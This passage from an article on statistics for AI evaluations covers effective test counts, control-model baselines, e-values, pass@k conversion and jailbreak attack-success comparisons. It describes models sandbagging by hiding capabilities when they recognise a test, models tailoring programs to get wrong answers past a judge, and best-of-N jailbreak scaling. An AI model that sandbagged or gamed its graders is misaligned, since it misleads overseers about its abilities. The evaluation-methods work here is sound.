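Geneticists often test thousands of variants and need an effective number of tests. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests of those variants give similar results. Several widely used methods estimate the effective number from a table of correlations, and evaluators could try them on related prompts.

Suppose prompts A and B are near-copies whose scores have a correlation of 0.8, and prompt C is unrelated to both:

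| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The methods start from the table's eigenvalues, which divide the total variation among uncorrelated components. The component shared by A and B has an eigenvalue of 1.8, the difference between them has 0.2, and C has 1. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, here 3. They would all be 1 if the three prompts were independent, and 3, 0 and 0 if the prompts were identical.

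- **Nyholt's method** uses the variance of the eigenvalues, here 0.64. With m tests, the effective number is 1 + (m − 1) × (1 − variance ÷ m), which gives 2.57.
- **Li and Ji's method** counts 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1, and adds the fractional part of every eigenvalue. The 1.8 contributes 1.8, the 1 contributes 1 and the 0.2 contributes 0.2, for a total of 3.
- **Galwey's method** adds up the square roots of the eigenvalues, squares the sum and divides by the sum of the eigenvalues. This gives 2.59.

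If the scores follow a bell curve, we can also calculate the true effective number directly. It is about 2.5 when the local p-value is 5%, and about 2.7 when it is 0.1%. The number rises because two correlated scores are less likely to be extreme together when the threshold is higher. Nyholt's and Galwey's estimates are close here, but they don't change with the threshold, so they can't be right at every threshold.

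Li and Ji's method counts the near-copies as two full tests. It would do so even if their correlation were 0.99, and would drop to one only if they were identical. In larger tables it can make the opposite error and count too few. Halle and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 neighbouring genetic variants from a study of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They chose each threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, then calculated the chance it actually gave:

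| Method | Effective number of tests | Chance of any false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 702 | 5.0% |
| Nyholt | 994 | 3.5% |
| Li and Ji | 424 | 7.8% |
| Galwey | 397 | 8.3% |

The result can also depend on how the researcher divides up the tests. In another example, Halle and colleagues took 1,000 tests in 100 unrelated blocks of ten, with a correlation of 0.7 within each block. Nyholt's formula gave 559 effective tests when applied to each block and summed, but 996 when applied to all 1,000 tests at once. Correcting for 559 tests let the false-alarm rate rise to 6.9%, while correcting for 996 kept it at 4.0%.

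These failures are not surprising, since the methods do not start from the false-alarm rate. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016) points out that there is no mathematical justification for assuming that the methods control this rate. They can still work well in some cases. For example, *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that Li and Ji's method agreed well with simulations.

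The choice of method can decide whether a result is significant. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, give the example of a gene with 23 tests. Nyholt's method estimated the effective number of tests as 20, Li and Ji's as 15 and Galwey's as 13. The corrected p-values were 0.060, 0.045 and 0.039, so the gene was significant at the 5% level under Li and Ji's and Galwey's methods but not under Nyholt's. A researcher who tried all three and reported the most favourable result would be adding another selection step to the search.

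Evaluators also need a way to estimate the correlations. Geneticists can measure how often variants occur together, but according to the documentation for *meff*, a software function that implements these methods, there is no general way to construct the table of correlations. An evaluator could run every prompt on the same practice tasks and correlate the results. If some tasks are much harder than others, though, even very different prompts will have correlated results, and the estimate will include task difficulty even if the claim doesn't call for it.

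Researchers can do without a table by repeating the whole search on data with no real effect, as physicists do with simulated background. *DisCo P-ad* treats one version of this, shuffling the data, as the gold standard for judging the eigenvalue methods. In a related approach, described in *Independent test assessment using the extreme value distribution theory*, researchers simulated 1,000 traits with no genetic cause, tested about 6.5 million variants against each, and kept the smallest p-value each time. The distribution of these p-values matched what 947,109 independent tests would produce.

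An evaluator who can repeat the whole search where the effect is absent can estimate the effective number from the average smallest p-value. With M independent tests, that average is 1/(M + 1). If an evaluator tries 60 prompts and the smallest p-value averages 0.05 over many repeats, the search behaves roughly like 19 independent tests. Because the effective number can change with the threshold, the evaluator should also calculate the global p-value directly from the repeats.

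## When later attempts learn from earlier ones

The previous section's methods suit attempts that an evaluator could have listed in advance. In many searches, though, each attempt depends on earlier results, because a tester or an automatic prompt optimiser looks at the failed programs and rewrites the prompt. Readers can then no longer judge from the number of attempts how much of the best result could be due to luck.

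### Why there is no fixed effective number

Suppose a prompt has ten optional features, such as a worked example or a reminder to test the code, and none of them affects the long-run score, which is 50% for every version of the prompt. On the 100 tasks in the test, each feature still raises or lowers the score slightly by chance. Together, these effects give the score of any one version a standard deviation of 5 points. The evaluator runs one version, then adds or removes each feature in turn and keeps every change that raises the score.

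This takes 11 runs. The best of 11 unrelated prompts would score about 58 on average. But the evaluator has kept the lucky setting of every feature, so the winning prompt is the best of all 1,024 combinations. It scores 62.6 on average, about as high as the best of 100 unrelated prompts. An evaluator who tried 11 combinations at random would also get a best score of about 58. The effective number of attempts depends on how the evaluator searched, so nobody can work it out from the 11 runs alone.

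Feedback can also help a model satisfy a flawed judge. If the hidden tests pass 1% of wrong programs, five independent attempts by a model that can't do the task produce a false pass about 5% of the time. If the model instead sees which tests it failed and tailors its next program to them, the chance of a false pass might double with each revision, from 1% on the first attempt to 16% on the fifth. Five attempts would then produce a false pass about 28% of the time.

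Choosing a metric, cutoff or subset after seeing the results adds further chances, as the first section explained. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, Krishnamachari (2026) tells researchers to name one primary metric before the experiment, stick with it, and report every configuration, including those that did badly. An attempt log helps less with these choices, because it can't list the analyses the evaluator would have tried if the results had been different.

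### Retrying with feedback

Revision can also produce real successes that repetition alone would not. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. Under pass@k, the model is given only the task on each attempt. Seq@K also gives it its earlier answers and some feedback on each, and stops when the model succeeds or has used K attempts. The score is the share of tasks the model solves.

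The study tested 16 models on seven benchmarks covering coding, complex instruction-following, specialist reasoning, research and medicine. The feedback was a bare statement that the attempt had failed, details from the judge such as which tests failed, or a critique written by a language model.

On CLBench DKR, a test of specialist reasoning, independent attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks, while attempts with feedback solved up to 50%. The table shows five models that received critiques based on the grading criteria. The last column estimates how many independent attempts would match five attempts with feedback, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N.

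| Model | Solved on first attempt | Solved within five, with feedback | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 40.0% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3% | 26.7% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 11 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 3.3% | 36.7% | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 50.0% | No number is enough |

These equivalents are rough, because there were only 30 tasks and no model solved more than two on its first attempt. They are also probably too low, because the formula treats all tasks as equally hard. Even so, five attempts can count for more than five independent ones when each builds on the last, whereas four attempts in the SRE-Bench results were worth only about 1.4.

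Evaluators can't use results from ordinary repeated sampling to predict how much a model will gain from feedback. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, success within five attempts with feedback had a correlation of 0.68 with success within five ordinary samples, but much of that came from the first attempt, which is essentially the same in both methods. When Yen and colleagues looked only at the gains from attempts two through five, the correlation was −0.08.

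Feedback can widen or narrow the gap between models. On HumanEval Pro, a coding test, the best and worst models were 10.8 percentage points apart with independent attempts and 51.7 points apart with feedback. On AdvancedIF, which tests instruction following, the gap shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7. An evaluator who uses independent attempts to choose the most capable model may therefore pick the wrong one. In a simulated selection on HumanEval Pro, the model chosen by pass@5 on ten tasks solved 70.8% of new tasks when it received feedback, while the model chosen by Seq@3 solved 96.8%.

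Much depends on what the feedback contains. On CLBench DKR, Yen and colleagues counted how many of the requirements that a first attempt had missed were met in the best later attempt:

| What the model received | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the grading criteria | 36.8% |
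| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

On the coding tests, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 to 26 points when told only that its code had failed, presumably because it could work out why. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions.

The report of an evaluation that allows revision should therefore describe the feedback the model or attacker received. In a jailbreak test, an attacker who sees only the model's replies has much less information than one who also sees the judge's criteria. Real attackers rarely have the criteria, though an expert may be able to guess them.

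### Searches that adapt to the data in physics

Physicists meet the same problem when they search with machine learning. In a traditional search, the signal template is fixed, so a fluctuation can imitate a particle only if it has roughly the template's shape. A machine learning model instead learns from the data what a signal might look like. Grosso and colleagues explain that it can adapt to a fluctuation of any shape, anywhere in the data, during a single round of training. The effective number of places searched depends on how finely the model can distinguish regions of the data, and for most models nobody sets this directly.

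Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, start with a simple example. They simulate 25,000 events with no signal, divide most of the area the events cover into 25 squares, and pick the square with the largest excess relative to expectation. Then they calculate a p-value for that square as if it were the only one. When they pick and test the square using the same events, the p-values are much too small. If the squares fluctuated independently, for example, at least one would have a p-value below 1% in about 22% of datasets. Testing the chosen square on fresh events gives correct p-values. A neural network trained to find excesses showed essentially the same pattern.

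Fresh events are hard to get, so physicists often divide their data into five parts. They train a network on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeat this until they have tested on every part, and combine the results. Hein and colleagues found that this reduces the error but does not remove it. A large fluctuation tends to remain visible in several parts, so the network finds it repeatedly and the five tests are not independent.

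Gross and Vitells's upcrossing shortcut generally fails for machine learning searches, so the reliable correction is to repeat the whole search, including the training, on many datasets without a signal. Grosso and colleagues regard this as the gold standard where it is feasible, because it gives correct p-values and still uses all the data for the search. At 5σ, it would require a separate round of training for each of about 10 million simulations.

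Physicists can make the correction smaller by limiting what the model can learn, for example by stopping its training early, but the model may then miss signals with fine detail. An evaluator could similarly restrict a prompt optimiser to a short list of edits, which would make a lucky high score less likely but might leave out the edit that works.

### Running the same search on control models

Evaluators who use a 5% threshold need far fewer repetitions than physicists do. They can apply the physicists' remedy with control models:

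1. Write down the whole procedure, including who or what revises the prompts, what feedback they see, the budget, the stopping rule and the judge.
2. Run it from the beginning, several times, on a model known to lack the capability.
3. Do the same on a model known to have it.
4. Run it on the model under test, with the same budget, and compare.

The control runs, on the model without the capability, show what the search can produce from luck and judging errors alone. The evaluator gets a global p-value by counting the control runs that did at least as well as the run on the tested model, adding one, and dividing by the number of control runs plus one. With 19 control runs, none of which did as well, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. The evaluator does not have to estimate an effective number of attempts, because the control runs include the same revisions, choices and judging errors.

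The runs on the model with the capability show whether the search would have found it. Researchers can build such a model by hiding a known ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers then train the models further without the password and measure how much of the ability returns. An evaluator could use the same models to test a prompt search.

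Some searches need no control model. Suppose an evaluator has run two models on the same tasks and then looks through several metrics, cutoffs and subsets for the largest difference between them. The evaluator can randomly swap the two models' labels on each task and repeat the whole search on the relabelled results. After 1,000 rounds, the share in which the largest difference is at least as big as the original one estimates the global p-value. Grosso and colleagues recommend such permutation tests when the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. These tests suit searches through finished results, but they don't work when early results determined which prompts the evaluator ran next, because different results would have led to different prompts.

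### What a success or a failure is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how to turn the control runs into a measure of evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure gets a harmful result from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is in the two cases. It is also the number by which the result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe:

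likelihood ratio for a success = q₁ ÷ q₀

likelihood ratio for a failure = (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

In the earlier example of a campaign with q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 9, and a failure divides them by 9. Even odds therefore become a 90% chance after a success and a 10% chance after a failure. The same formulas work for a capability, with q₁ measured on a model that has it and q₀ on one that lacks it.

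| q₁ | q₀ | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 90 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 1.5 |

Reducing q₀ from 10% to 1% makes a success ten times stronger as evidence but hardly changes the value of a failure. Raising q₁ from 90% to 99% instead makes a failure ten times stronger and hardly changes the value of a success. To show that a model has a capability, an evaluator should therefore focus on the control model that lacks it. The control model that has the capability matters more when the aim is to show that it is absent. A weak search, as in the fourth row, can still produce convincing successes, but its failures are almost no evidence that the capability is absent.

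In the last row, the attack works on nearly every model, so its result is weak evidence about any particular one. Even five consecutive failures would divide the odds by only 7.6, less than a single failure does in the first row. An attack success rate measured on unsafe models gives only q₁, so readers can't tell the first row from the last.

The formula for several failures multiplies the ratios together, which is valid only if the trials are independent. When testers revise as they go, the paper counts the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared notes. According to the paper, evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each prompt separately.

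### Cost and the shortage of good controls

Measuring q₁ and q₀ takes many campaigns. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 on each control model and succeeds 18 times on one and twice on the other. The best estimates of q₁ and q₀ are then 90% and 10%, but the 95% confidence intervals run from 68% to 99% and from 1% to 32%. If the true rates were roughly 68% and 32%, a failure on the tested model would divide the odds by only about 2.2 instead of 9.

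If each campaign makes 90 attempts at $2 each, the 40 control campaigns cost $7,200. Human testers who need a week per campaign would take 40 weeks and would learn from one campaign to the next, so automated searches are much easier to check this way. The evaluator should keep testers from knowing which model is the control, since they may not try as hard on a model they expect to fail.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that AI developers routinely build models that have the capability and could serve as positive controls, but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. It considers q₀ harder to measure. Evaluators who can't measure q₀ can use an upper limit, which makes a failure look like weaker evidence than it is.

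A model that lacks one capability usually lacks others too. An older or smaller model that can't carry out a cyberattack may also write less convincing wrong answers, and so fool the judge less often than the tested model would. The measured q₀ would then be too low, and successes would look more impressive than they should. A version of the tested model trained without the relevant material would be a closer match, but few outside evaluators could obtain one.

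Positive controls have a different weakness. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies sandbagging, in which models deliberately underperform on tests, and warns that it may be easier to elicit capabilities from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of goals they have developed or their own reasoning about the situation. The paper also acknowledges that its experiment, with ten specially trained models and one team trying to detect the sandbagging, was too small for any statistical guarantee.

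A model that recognises a test can therefore make a failed search look much more informative than it is. Suppose the search succeeds 90% of the time on the positive control and 10% of the time on the negative control, but would succeed only 30% of the time on a tested model that has the capability and hides it. The evaluator would think that a failure divides the odds that the model has the capability by 9, when it should divide them by only about 1.3.

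### Repeated looks at the data

Evaluators also adapt when they decide, after each batch of results, whether to continue. If a two-sided test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once, checking it at five equally spaced points raises that chance to about 14%, and checking it at 20 raises it to about 25%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who checks the p-value continuously, with no limit on the data, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

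Repeated looks matter less at the physicists' 5σ threshold because false significance grows very slowly with the number of observations. Grosso and colleagues give the largest significance expected after n observations as roughly √(2 ln(ln n)), which is about 2.3σ after a million. That is still well above the 1.6σ needed to pass a one-sided 5% threshold.

Medical researchers account for repeated looks at the data by scheduling a few interim checks with stricter thresholds, or by deciding how to spread the permitted false-positive risk over the trial. Both require some planning, whereas e-values let the evaluator look at any time and stop for any reason.

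An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings from betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A gambler who starts with $1 and ends with $20 has evidence that the hypothesis is false. If it were true, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ending with $20, because a 5% chance of $20 is already worth $1 on average.

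The gambler can keep betting as new results arrive. Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence:

chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true

For α = 5%, the target is $20. The limit applies to the whole game, so the gambler can check the balance after every bet and stop once it reaches the target.

Return to the hidden tests that pass 1% of wrong programs. The null hypothesis is that the model can't solve the task, so each attempt has at most a 1% chance of passing. The evaluator bets that the pass rate is 5%. Each pass multiplies the capital by 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96. If the true rate is 1%, these two outcomes average exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Suppose the 12th, 20th and 31st programs pass:

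| Attempts so far | Passes | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | $3.18 |
| 20 | 2 | $11.90 |
| 30 | 2 | $7.88 |
| 31 | 3 | $39.39 |

The evaluator can stop at the 31st attempt and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, however often they checked. The p-value is 1 divided by the highest capital reached, or about 2.5%. If the evaluator had fixed the number of attempts at 31 in advance, the same results would have given a p-value of about 0.4%, so the freedom to stop at any time raises the p-value. With a single pass in 90 attempts, the evaluator would end with at most 13 cents, whenever the pass came, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that such a result is almost no evidence.

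The evaluator can also rewrite the prompt or change the size of the next bet between attempts. This is valid as long as each attempt is fresh and has at most a 1% chance of a false pass, whatever happened before. If the model learns from feedback how to get wrong programs past the tests, the chance of a false pass rises above 1%, the game is no longer fair, and the guarantee fails.

Zhou and colleagues use e-values in audits that look for groups of inputs on which an AI system does badly. The auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results and bets that the system will perform below a set standard on it. In one experiment, the system extracted information about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories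 without being told which they were. In another experiment, an auditor that already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

They also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will not find a weakness. They prove that no valid test can usefully support this claim until the auditor has used up an agreed budget, because an adaptive auditor might still be learning. Auditors with weak strategies often passed systems that did have a weakness, so passing such an audit was little evidence that a system was reliable.

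### Averaging over configurations

E-values remove the problem of repeated looks, but an evaluator who tries many configurations still has to account for having tried them all. Suppose the evaluator bets $1 on each of 20 configurations. Under the null hypothesis, each bet has a 5% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays nothing, so its average payout is $1.

If the bets are independent, at least one pays $20 about 64% of the time. The highest payout has an expected value of about $12.80, so it is not an e-value, and an evaluator who reported it would raise a false alarm 64% of the time instead of 5%. The average of the 20 payouts is an e-value because its expected value is still $1. This holds even if the configurations tend to win and lose together, since correlation doesn't affect the expected value of a sum. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) counts this ease of combination as an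 important advantage over p-values, and *E-values* (2019) treats the arithmetic mean as central among the valid ways to combine them.

Averaging still corrects for a wide search. If one of 20 configurations reaches $20 and the others lose everything, the average is $1, which is no evidence. To raise the average to $20, that configuration would have to reach $400. This is as strict as a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value of 1/400.

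The evaluator can bet more on some prompts than on others. If half the money goes on one favourite prompt, that stake needs to grow only 40-fold. Grosso and colleagues note that the weights must be fixed in advance, which forces researchers to state where they are looking and how much they expect from each place. An evaluator who expects to think of new prompts later can hold back part of the money to bet on them, counting only attempts made after placing the bet.

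## Converting a success rate to a different number of attempts

Suppose one developer reports that model A solved 30% of 100 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. Another reports that model B solved 40% of 100 similar tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Model B's higher success rate may be due to its having four times as many attempts. To compare the models, we need to know how many tasks model B would have solved within five attempts.

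The methods below apply to fresh attempts with the same prompt and settings. They don't work when the model or tester revises after each failure.

### The pass@k estimator

Suppose an evaluator made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded. For any k up to n, the standard estimate is:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If we draw k of the recorded attempts at random, the fraction is the chance that all k are failures; any other draw contains at least one success.

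If model B solved a task in 2 of 20 attempts, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible sets of five attempts (55.3%) contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is therefore 44.7%.

The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex. Researchers had been using pass@k since 2019, but they estimated it by making k attempts at each task and counting the tasks solved. That estimate is right on average but noisy, because each task scores either 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each of 164 problems and used them to calculate pass@k for k up to 100.

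The extra attempts make the estimate less variable. For a task with a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, an estimate of that chance from exactly ten attempts has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 32 points with 20 attempts and to 22 points with 40. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making two to four times as many attempts as the largest k.

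To convert model B's result, we apply the formula to each task and average the answers:

| Successes in 20 attempts | Number of tasks | Estimated success within five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0% |
| 1 | 15 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 44.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 98.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 100% |

The average is about 23%, so model A's 30% is now the higher figure.

If the developer had published only the 40%, we could still set limits, apart from sampling error, on model B's success rate within five attempts. It can't exceed the rate within 20 attempts, so it is at most 40%. It is lowest if all the tasks are equally hard. In that case, the 60% chance of failing 20 times is the chance of failing five times raised to the fourth power. The chance of failing five times is then 88%, so the success rate is at least 12%. The same reasoning puts model A's rate within 20 attempts between 30% and 76%.

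An evaluator who stopped at the first success can't use the formula, because stopping early distorts the count. But the share of tasks solved by the fifth attempt is still a fair estimate of the success rate within five attempts.

The n in the formula must count complete attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine the error of counting the tests applied to a single program instead. With this error, a program that passes four of its ten tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, although both programs failed. In a simulated benchmark, the error produced scores of 96% to 98% where the correct figures were between 0% and 12.5%.

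### Why the simple formula goes wrong

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k converts a success rate to k attempts exactly if p is the true success rate on one task, but evaluators have only a measured rate.

Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, so its true chance of success within five is 41%. An evaluator makes five attempts, measures the success rate p and calculates 1 − (1 − p)^k with k = 5. Over many repetitions, these estimates average only 30%. As p rises, the chance of failure, (1 − p)^k, falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Underestimating p therefore raises the predicted chance of failure by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues' estimator avoids this bias.

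Using one average rate for many unequal tasks causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving one task in ten and never solves the other nine. Its average success rate is 5%, and the simple formula predicts success on 64% of tasks within 20 attempts. The true figure is about 10%, because extra attempts help on only one task in ten. For model B, whose average rate is 11.75%, the formula predicts 46% within five attempts and 92% within 20. The correct figures are 23% and 40%.

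Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark problems with one attempt each. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts each would have solved 97% of them, but Codex solved only 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The problems varied widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues give three examples with success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Because of this variation, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates pass@k for each task before averaging.

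A conversion is also valid only for the settings used in the original attempts. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one of many is correct. If a curve uses the best temperature at each k, each point is also a best-of-many result, selected from the temperatures tried.

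Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a success. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the hidden tests to pick out a correct program, but 44.5% when they submitted the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token.

### Power laws

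On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by the same factor. Over a set of tasks, the share still unsolved often falls much more slowly, following a power law k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the average success rate can improve slowly with more attempts even though the chance of failing each task falls exponentially. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most tasks with per-attempt success rates well above 1/k, and few with rates well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many tasks have rates below about 1/k. If some harder tasks always remain, that share shrinks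 slowly.

| Attempts | Chance of no success on one task with p = 5% | Share unsolved if success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears only if the share of tasks with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b when x is small. They checked this explanation on 128 maths problems and on 159 harmful requests to several commercial and open models. Success on each problem or request improved exponentially.

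One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate. A curve can also level off completely if some tasks are impossible, as in the example where nine in ten tasks never succeed. A power law that fits the first 100 attempts may therefore fail at 10,000.

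### Predicting beyond the attempts made

If k is larger than n, Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't apply and evaluators have to extrapolate. The usual method was to plot success against k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that this method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. One problem is that all the points on the line come from the same attempts, so they share errors.

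An alternative method fits a beta-binomial model, which describes how success rates vary between tasks, and spends most of the attempts on the hardest tasks. A test on maths problems, coding problems and harmful requests used 10,000 recorded attempts per task to check the method's predictions. For some models, the squared error was less than a tenth of that of earlier methods. The method assumes that each attempt starts afresh, and there were too few recorded attempts to test predictions for tasks with success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

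Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a similar model to predict how often jailbreaks succeed. They measure success within n attempts and extend it to a larger number N:

success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted beta distribution and plays the same role as b in the power law. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80%. If α could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the prediction ranges from 75% to 84%.

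Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, with 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Their largest error was about 6 points, when they predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Applying the simple formula to each request's measured rate gave an average error of 12.04 points.

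They also estimated how many attempts it would take to succeed on 95% of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, respectively.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates across different queries instead of repeated attempts at one request. It uses 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are much less precise than Feng and colleagues' result, but they cover a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one.

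These methods work only if the assumed pattern of task difficulty is roughly right, and a small number of attempts per task can't confirm that. Suppose a model solves one task once in 1,000 attempts on average and can never solve another. With 16 attempts at each, it will fail every attempt at both tasks 98% of the time, although its chances of solving them within 1,000 attempts are very different.

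In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that n attempts per task generally can't determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many tasks the evaluator uses. Two sets of tasks can produce the same pattern of successes in 16 attempts per task and still have different success rates at 1,000.

They measured the size of this uncertainty using published records of 10,000 attempts per task by two Llama 3 models. The last two columns show every unsolved share at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per task, if the evaluator had an unlimited number of similar tasks:

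| Tasks and model size | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Competition maths, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School maths, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Competition coding, 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

The ranges from 64 attempts are narrow, but Singh and Singh also give a deliberately cautious 95% interval that allows for the limited number of tasks in real evaluations. With 16 attempts at each of 128 competition maths problems, this interval typically ran from almost zero to 42% for the smaller model.

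The beta-binomial model did poorly on the school maths problems. Fitted to 64 attempts per problem, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was about 0.2%. A single problem, which the AI model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, accounted for the whole difference. On the other three sets, the beta-binomial model overestimated the unsolved share by between 6% and 43%.

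The school maths error is only 0.2 percentage points, so it would hardly affect an average like the one Feng and colleagues report. But the forecast of the unsolved share is off by a factor of about 200, which matters if the claim is about whether the hardest task will stay unsolved. Evaluators should therefore measure a forecast's error in the units relevant to their claim.

### Two studies of jailbreak comparisons

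These conversions matter in practice for attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues, whose criticism of comparing 392 responses with one appeared earlier, point out that such problems often cannot be corrected afterwards unless researchers keep very detailed records. They ran new experiments because the existing logs were not enough.

The 392 responses came from 49 sampling settings with eight responses each. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

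Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate for one response, but over 49 responses the small chances added up. Two settings with the same success rate for one attempt can therefore have very different rates for 49 attempts, and no formula can calculate the difference from the one-attempt average alone.

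Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well an attacker could do by repeating a request. They used 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each. For the small Llama 2 model, Chu and colleagues reported 88% success for the strongest method, with a margin of 4 points, and 31% for plain requests with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded.

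Most of the strongest method's apparent advantage may therefore have come from more attempts. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different judges. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for current models. Some requests were also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test.

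In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 requests. On one model, a method called rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while a method called DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one. When the researchers allowed each method up to five responses per request, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

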